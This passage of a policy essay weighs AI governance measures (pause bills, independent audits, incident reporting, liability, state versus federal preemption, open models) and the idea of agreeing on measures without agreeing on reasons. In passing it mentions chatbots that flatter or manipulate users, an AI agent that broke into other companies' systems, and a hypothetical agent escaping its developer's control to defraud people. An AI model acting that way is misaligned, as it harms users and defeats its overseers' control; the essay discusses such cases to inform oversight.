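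A pause could help some workers by delaying the AI that would replace them. But existing models could still write advertisements, flatter users and do trainees' work. The country would also lose or delay the benefits of the new models, and it might gain little safety if foreign developers continued. The bill has not become law, and if it passes, President Trump would probably veto it because he opposes a slowdown.

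### Audits, incident reports and liability

Independent audits could reduce both kinds of harm. Whether auditors are checking a chatbot for manipulation or for loss of control, they need access to the model, honest records and a contract that doesn't let the company suppress bad news. In September California passed two laws on such auditors. One sets up a framework for auditing whether AI systems comply with state law, and the other creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

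The two concerns need different tests. California will require chatbot operators to test their safety controls with a representative sample of children and parents, which would not show whether an agent breaks into other companies' systems. A shared auditing profession would save money on licensing and access, but it would still need both psychologists and security experts. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient if the companies they check choose and pay them. The FRONTIER Act would require a congressional watchdog to report each year on whether the outside organisations were still independent of the AI industry.

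Incident reports help regulators spot patterns that no single company can see. One parent's complaint about a chatbot may look like bad luck, but 500 similar complaints would point to a fault in the product. Likewise, a regulator who had known about the first AI break-in could have warned other developers to check their test environments. To encourage reporting, the EU code specifies that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also defines near misses, which are the most useful cases for preventing disasters because people can learn from them before anyone dies.

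Utah nearly combined several of these measures in one law. A bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, would have required large developers to publish a plan for public safety and, if children were likely to use their chatbots, a plan for protecting them. Companies would have had to report incidents within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Opposition to state regulation seems to have stopped it, rather than a dispute about which harms mattered most.

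Liability reduces harm by making companies pay for it. Two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let people sue the developers and operators of agents that hack into systems. But lawsuits need an identifiable victim and defendant. When a chatbot harms a child, both are identifiable, but a graduate who never got an interview can't tell which company to sue, if any.

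Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible harm grows. Suppose a company worth 50 billion dollars takes a 1% risk of causing 10 trillion dollars in damage. The expected harm to society is 100 billion dollars, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most 500 million dollars. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap up to the insured amount, but no one could bring a claim after human extinction.

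### Where one protection costs another

The EU code gives manipulation and catastrophe equal status but leaves most other present harms to a company's judgement. Mental health, discrimination, economic security and the concentration of power appear only as examples for companies to draw on when they look for further risks. Even then, a risk qualifies only if it is specific to the most advanced models, whereas a cheap image generator can take work from an illustrator. Creative variety isn't among the examples. The code therefore gives catastrophe more weight than inequality, although the EU can still deal with wages through other laws.

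In the United States, the main conflict is over which state laws Congress should override. The FRONTIER Act, as summarised in July, would put action on present harms first. States could keep laws that protect minors and laws that apply to everyone, but they could not impose new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. The summary names SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as targets. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main authors, has since proposed that stronger state laws should survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that her changes would also add audits of AI that helps to build its successors, and that her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to them.

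*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia wants states to handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This would let each level of government act without waiting for the other. But some incidents would fall under both jurisdictions, such as an agent that escaped its developer's control and defrauded people in 30 states.

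Opposition to regulation can weaken protections against both present harms and catastrophe. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and in May 2026 the state replaced the law before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the new version removes many safety and testing requirements. The change weakened protection against present harms without reducing catastrophic risk.

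Compensating workers and writers with money tied to AI could create another conflict, because people who now want AI restrained could end up with a financial interest in its growth. Warner's fund for workers would draw on revenue linked to the depreciation of AI data centres, so a pause that stopped companies from building new ones would eventually reduce the money available for retraining. Writers who came to depend on licence fees from AI companies would also lose income if those companies had to stop training models.

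Freely downloadable models present a similar difficulty. Restricting them would make it harder for fraudsters to tune a persuasive model and for criminals to remove safeguards, so it would reduce manipulation and some catastrophic risks. It would also leave more power with the few companies that run closed models, which would worsen the inequality that Gordon fears.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

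People can support the same audit for different reasons. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends this kind of cooperation, which it calls an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law. It suits cases in which people need to act soon but can't expect to settle their underlying disagreement in time. One of the paper's examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries adopted without agreeing on where rights come from.

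Stix and Maas suggest four areas for agreement: how researchers publish work that others could misuse, military AI, the integrity of public debate, and people's freedom from hidden control of what they see and believe. One person might support rules against AI disinformation to protect next year's election, and another because a confused public couldn't respond to a dangerous AI. Manipulation fits two of the four areas, but wages and creative work fit none. For those two, agreement might have to start from gradual disempowerment, which gives people worried about catastrophe a reason to care whether workers are still needed.

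The paper also argues that a united group of experts has more influence on governments. In the 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-missile systems agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. In nanotechnology, a public quarrel between two leading figures turned the field's debate into a caricature. These cases make the argument plausible, but they are too few to show that unity explains the different outcomes. California passed laws on both chatbots and catastrophic risk while the two camps were still criticising each other.

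Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements have weaknesses. An agreement may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It may also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst agreements rest on a phrase like "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything. A fairly specific rule can have the same problem, as New York's ban on flattery does because it leaves "flattery" undefined.

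An agreement on audits could avoid this by naming the tests, who runs them and who sees the results. It would be most likely to break down when a model failed a test. Someone worried about manipulation might be satisfied if the company kept the model out of its chatbot until it had fixed the fault, while someone worried about loss of control might also want the company to stop using the model internally, to prevent a rogue deployment. The two could still agree on the tests now and negotiate internal use separately.
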